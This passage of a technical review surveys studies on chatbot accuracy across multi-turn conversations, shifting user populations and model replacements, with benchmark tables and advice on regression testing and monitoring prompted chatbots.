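In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks for eight models, including several from later in 2026. The table shows accuracy with the complete instruction, then with the same information given in pieces. For comparison, the first row gives Laban and Hayashi's results for GPT-4.1.

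| Model | Code | Maths | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 97 → 73 | 92 → 71 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The gap has nearly closed in code for most of these models, but there is little sign of progress in the other three tasks since GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies' work on coding assistants may explain the difference. If so, models can learn this skill but do not automatically apply it to other tasks.

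The comparison with GPT-4.1 is only approximate because Chen and colleagues scored just the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi used a more lenient method, ending a conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer. In the database results, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 model all scored exactly 42.06%, so something in the test may be limiting their scores. Stronger models are now available.

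Other recent tests show smaller losses. In *ToolTurns*, where each message makes a new request that depends on the conversation so far, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the third. The judge lacked some of the evidence from earlier turns, which may have lowered the later scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests questions about documents. Without a search step, scores were only 1.5 points out of 100 lower when the pieces were spread over several messages than when they were given as a list. The large losses seem to occur mainly when a late detail changes an answer the model has already worked out.

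Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the user considers a change. In one example, a customer buying four bags suggests two instead, and then either confirms the change or decides to stay with four. Averaged across all eight models and four tasks, accuracy was:

| Conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Details in pieces, no change | 55.4% |
| User adds two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
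| User suggests a change and confirms it | 49.9% |
| User suggests a change and then rejects it | 47.4% |

Much of the loss came from the extra messages, since harmless clarifications also lowered accuracy. But a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by a further 3.6 points, and the new errors often contained the value the user had rejected. Even when the whole task, the suggestion and the rejection were all in one message, accuracy was 7.5 points lower than with the task alone.

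Models differed widely in how they handled changes. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 62% across the four tasks with or without a confirmed change. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 44% in code when the user confirmed a new name for the program's main function. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier replies still contained the old prices.

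Training can reduce these errors too. Chen and colleagues raised the average accuracy of four open models by 10.8 points with a method similar to *Found in Conversation*. In their method, the teacher copy is given only the current version of the task. A developer who cannot retrain the model can have ordinary software store one current value for each detail and build the final booking from that record. If a customer writes "Thursday, no, Friday", the software should replace Thursday with Friday.

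## Whether a prompt keeps working when users or models change

A prompt that works at launch can stop working even if nobody edits it. The chatbot's users may come to differ from the people the developer tested it with, as when a restaurant becomes popular with students who write in fragments. Or the company that runs the model may retire it, and the prompt then has to work on a successor. Switching models is much cheaper with prompting than with fine-tuning. It is less certain that prompting also copes better with a change of users, because the largest study of changing users tested only fine-tuned models.

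### When the users change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) introduced LENS, a method for measuring how much users' messages shift and how that affects a model's performance. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from people who got free access in return for sharing what they wrote. They kept the English opening messages sent between April 2023 and May 2024 and grouped them by date, location and type of user (how early someone started and how much they wrote).

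For each pair of groups, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small model on messages and the replies from OpenAI's models. One copy trained on the old group. The other, the matched copy, trained on other messages from the group that supplied the test messages. Both copies answered 100 test messages, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. Across three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B), they trained 81 models and tested 192 pairs of groups.

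The main measure of distance, MAUVE, turns each message into a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state and sorts the messages into clusters. If P and Q are the shares of old and new messages in each cluster, it compares both with a series of mixtures:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

Suppose full sentences make up 90% of the booking chatbot's test messages but 50% of its real ones. An equal mixture of the two sets would have 70%, which matches neither set well and so lowers the score. Scores range from near 0, when the sets hardly overlap, to near 1, when they are nearly indistinguishable. The table also gives BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the sets share.

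| Groups compared | MAUVE | BLEU | Old copy lost | Old copy won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Different dates | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| Different types of user | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Different locations | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract describes this as large performance drops, with a 73% average loss. The 73% is the share of comparisons the old copy lost, not how much worse its answers were. A copy whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

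Distance and losses both grew with the time between the training messages and the test messages. Similarly, messages from Tokyo and California were unusually alike for two locations (a MAUVE of 0.54), and models trained on the Tokyo messages and tested on the California ones lost 77% of comparisons instead of the usual 88%. If this correlation holds for a developer's own users, a growing distance is a useful warning.

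This result does not prove that the new messages caused the losses, because other things also changed with the date. Various OpenAI models wrote the replies in WildChat, so the matched copy may have learned from better replies as well as more familiar messages. Having one model write all the replies would remove that explanation. The two copies also shared much of their training data when the gap was short, and less when it was long.

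In the table, the distance between groups is a poor predictor of how often the old copies lost. Types of user differed slightly less than dates did, yet the old copies lost about twice as often when the type of user changed. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason. Heavy users repeatedly sent the same templates with small changes, so a matched copy could have trained on messages very close to its test messages. Seegmiller and Preum also report no control in which both copies train on random samples of the same group. Wins and losses should balance in that control, and without it, a fault in the procedure is hard to rule out.

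These results, like Zhang and Yu's tests of classifiers trained on a single style, show a risk of fine-tuning on one group of users. They are weak evidence about prompted chatbots, because the study used only first messages and didn't test a general model with only a prompt. But a developer's test conversations can also go out of date, so it may help to measure the distance between them and recent messages. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 messages from each side of their comparison. A small restaurant might take months to collect that many, so average message length may be more practical to track.

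### When the model is replaced

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model can change while its name stays the same. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when prompted to, so prompts that relied on this reasoning became less effective.

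Companies now publish the dates when they will retire models, but many developers miss them. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Human coders classed only 40% of these late changes as repairs to a working product, so not all of the applications had failed. Longer notice seemed to help. Anthropic mostly gave 60 to 76 days' notice, and about 90% of changes away from its models came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

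A replacement model is often better on average but worse at some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running each of 900 test items 50 times per model. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Upgrade | Test | Average change | Items improved | Items worsened |
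|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Hard maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Hard maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The shares would probably be smaller for routine tasks, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes. But a developer who looked only at GPT-5.5's averages would have seen three gains and missed the items that got worse.

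Much of the drop in instruction-following was about format. The loss shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored differences such as surface formatting. A person reading the replies would hardly notice a change in format, but software that expects the date in an exact form could stop taking bookings.

Running each test once would also have missed many of the changes. Across all the comparisons, including a direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, 202 items reliably got worse. In one randomly chosen run per model, only 87 of those items went from right to wrong, and 10 went from wrong to right. Another 88 items went from right to wrong in the same runs, but the full set of runs did not show that they had reliably worsened.

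### What the prompt leaves unsaid

A chatbot may do things its developer likes that the prompt never asked for, such as reading booking details back before confirming them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how dependable such behaviour is. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), then wrote prompts that each stated only some of them.

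Models often met requirements that the prompt didn't state. In 41.1% of cases, they did so more than 98% of the time. They were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning about the weather when it matters. Most of the behaviour that helps with difficult users is conditional, such as asking again if the answer is unclear or dropping the small talk if the customer is in a hurry. Developers should therefore be especially wary of leaving it out of the prompt.

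Models were also more likely to lose a behaviour in an update if the prompt did not ask for it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. Most behaviour stayed the same or improved, but compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when the prompt did not state them, nearly twice the share as when it did. The later of two GPT-4o versions released in 2024 was 48% less likely than the earlier one to produce text that readers could skim.

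Models follow each requirement less reliably when the prompt states many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 79.7%. Searching automatically for the best subset of requirements to state raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by over 40%. But the best subset depends on what the model does by default, so developers have to repeat the search when the model changes.

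### Prompts that fit one model too closely

Developers often revise a prompt whenever the chatbot makes a mistake, so the prompt can become a list of corrections for one model's habits. If the old model rambles, for example, the developer may add "be extremely brief", and a newer model that is already terse may then leave out the confirmation. Automatic prompt optimizers can build up these corrections faster because they keep any wording that raises the score. *TextReg* (2026) describes how such prompts can accumulate instructions for special cases and then work poorly on new inputs, which is a form of overfitting.

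Tests of optimized prompts on other models have given mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model more than any other prompt helped its own, but it made five of seven other models worse at chess puzzles. A prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 improved all seven. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts between 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.

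Very short prompts can also fail when the model changes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes trimming the example in a prompt to the minimum that still worked on one model. Most trimmed prompts worked on other models, but in one setting the shortest, at about 29 tokens, averaged only 49% accuracy on the five other models. Trimming removes whatever the original model can fill in for itself, and another model may not fill it in the same way.

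The companies' own advice shows that an old prompt can give a newer model both too much instruction and too little. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help, and that this can make the new model's answers mechanical. But OpenAI warns that customer-facing chatbots may now need explicit instructions about warmth and personality. Anthropic similarly told developers in 2025 that they might have to ask Claude 4 models for extra effort that earlier models had made without being asked.

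This advice is compatible with the findings on unstated requirements if a prompt states the required results and leaves out most of the method. "Confirm the day, time and number of people before booking" should remain useful on any model. A required sequence of hidden notes, like the one that helped GPT-3.5-turbo interview employees in the study by Cuevas and colleagues, is worth testing again and perhaps deleting.

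Old prompts can also carry over well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a commercial question-answering system that mainly supports call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, they report that the old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models. For one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, neither rewriting by hand nor automatic tools clearly improved the prompt. The system answers only from documents it receives, so a model's default behaviour may affect its answers less than it would in an open conversation.

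### Prompting and fine-tuning under change

Si and colleagues compared prompted GPT-3 with smaller fine-tuned models, so they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by using the same models and examples for both methods. They invented languages made of symbols with strict grammars and gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings, either as training data or in the prompt. A model passed if it assigned higher probabilities to correct strings than to incorrect ones.

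Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language. On different languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the old one. If this carries over to chatbots, neither method would keep working when users change a great deal. It may not carry over, because strings of meaningless symbols are very different from conversations about, say, restaurant bookings. The prompts also contained only examples, so the experiment did not test whether a written instruction such as "ask again if the answer is unclear" applies more widely.

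Prompting did better than fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, in which Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in both ways. When its prompt included "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, the model could usually work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. It succeeded less often after fine-tuning on the same statements. On facts about fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored near zero when the question reversed the order of the training sentence, while the prompted one was almost always right. Adding rephrasings and inferences to the training data closed most of the gap. A restaurant's opening hours and rules therefore probably belong in the prompt, where the chatbot can apply them to questions nobody anticipated.

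Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to how the developer words an instruction. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with reworded instructions. The variation in scores between wordings fell by 54–71% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It did not fall reliably for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores already varied much less before fine-tuning.

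Prompted applications are easier to move to a new model than fine-tuned ones. Kim found that applications with only a prompt needed a median of 6 added lines of code, compared with 693 for fine-tuned ones, not counting the work of retraining. The fine-tuned group had only 62 applications, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Fine-tuning may give more predictable results once that work is done. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the models reached similar scores after fine-tuning but varied widely when they learned from the prompt. Developers who run an open model on their own computers can keep the old model and avoid a forced change.

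### Tests, logs and fixed rules around the model

Switching a prompted chatbot to another model takes little work, so developers may be tempted to change only the model's name in the code. In Kim's sample, 8% of the changes revised a prompt, and only 4.5% of the accompanying notes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had already argued that developers need regression tests for language models but that ordinary ones are unsuitable, partly because the same input can produce different outputs.

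The remedy is to run each test many times and measure the pass rate. Suppose the old model correctly handled "Thursday, no, Friday" 95% of the time and the new one does so 70% of the time. A single run will usually pass with either model. If the developer runs the test 20 times and investigates when four or more runs fail, they will detect the drop about 89% of the time. When nothing has changed, they will get a false alarm under 2% of the time.

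A set of tests can also save work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company, Tursio, whose first move to a new model took a couple of months. The company later cut this to a couple of weeks by running the tests, revising only the prompts that failed, and then running everything again. Some of the saving may have come from the staff's experience with the first move.

Casey and colleagues show how to make such a comparison when a language model grades the answers and makes mistakes. They first had people grade a sample. If the judge accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, then:

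true share correct = (share the judge accepts − F) / (T − F)

On the company's questions, their best judge accepted 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a rise from 80% to 85% in accepted answers would mean a rise from about 80% to 90% in correct ones. Their full method also allows for uncertainty in the two rates. They used it to choose Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper and faster than the old model and about 10 percentage points more accurate on those questions (90% interval: 4 to 16).

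Developers should add real messages to their tests as they arrive, because invented messages show only the problems the developer thought of. Abandoned conversations matter most, since a log of completed bookings leaves out the people who gave up. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking every important requirement, including those the prompt does not state. Seegmiller and Preum showed, by training models on matching messages, that data from current users can help fine-tuning, but the benefit of adding such messages to a prompted chatbot's tests still needs to be measured.

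Ordinary software can compensate for some changes in the model. In Xu and Wu's instruction tests, a program that tolerated the same format differences as the looser scoring would have avoided almost all of the 3.9-point loss, which gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Casey's team required every model to return its answer in a fixed structure with a flag for "I don't know". Two candidate models could not do this consistently, so the team rejected them before comparing their answers. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the prompt included examples of correct output.

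Software can also hide a failure. Coders found silent failures behind 8% of the model changes in Kim's validated sample. After the provider shut down a model, some programs turned the error into an apologetic chat message, and a dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A booking chatbot that asks customers to try again later could turn people away for weeks before anyone noticed. The software should alert the developer whenever a request to the model fails, whatever it tells the customer.

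Handing a conversation to a person is the last safeguard, but no study appears to have measured how much it helps when users or models change. How often it happens can also depend on the model. On the questions from Casey's company, Claude 3 Haiku answered "I don't know" 11.7% of the time and Qwen3-235B 1.1%. If that answer sent customers to staff, switching from Haiku to Qwen would cut handovers by about 90%, which is good only if Qwen's extra answers are right. The share of conversations handed over, and the share that should have been, therefore belong in the tests alongside the share of correct bookings.
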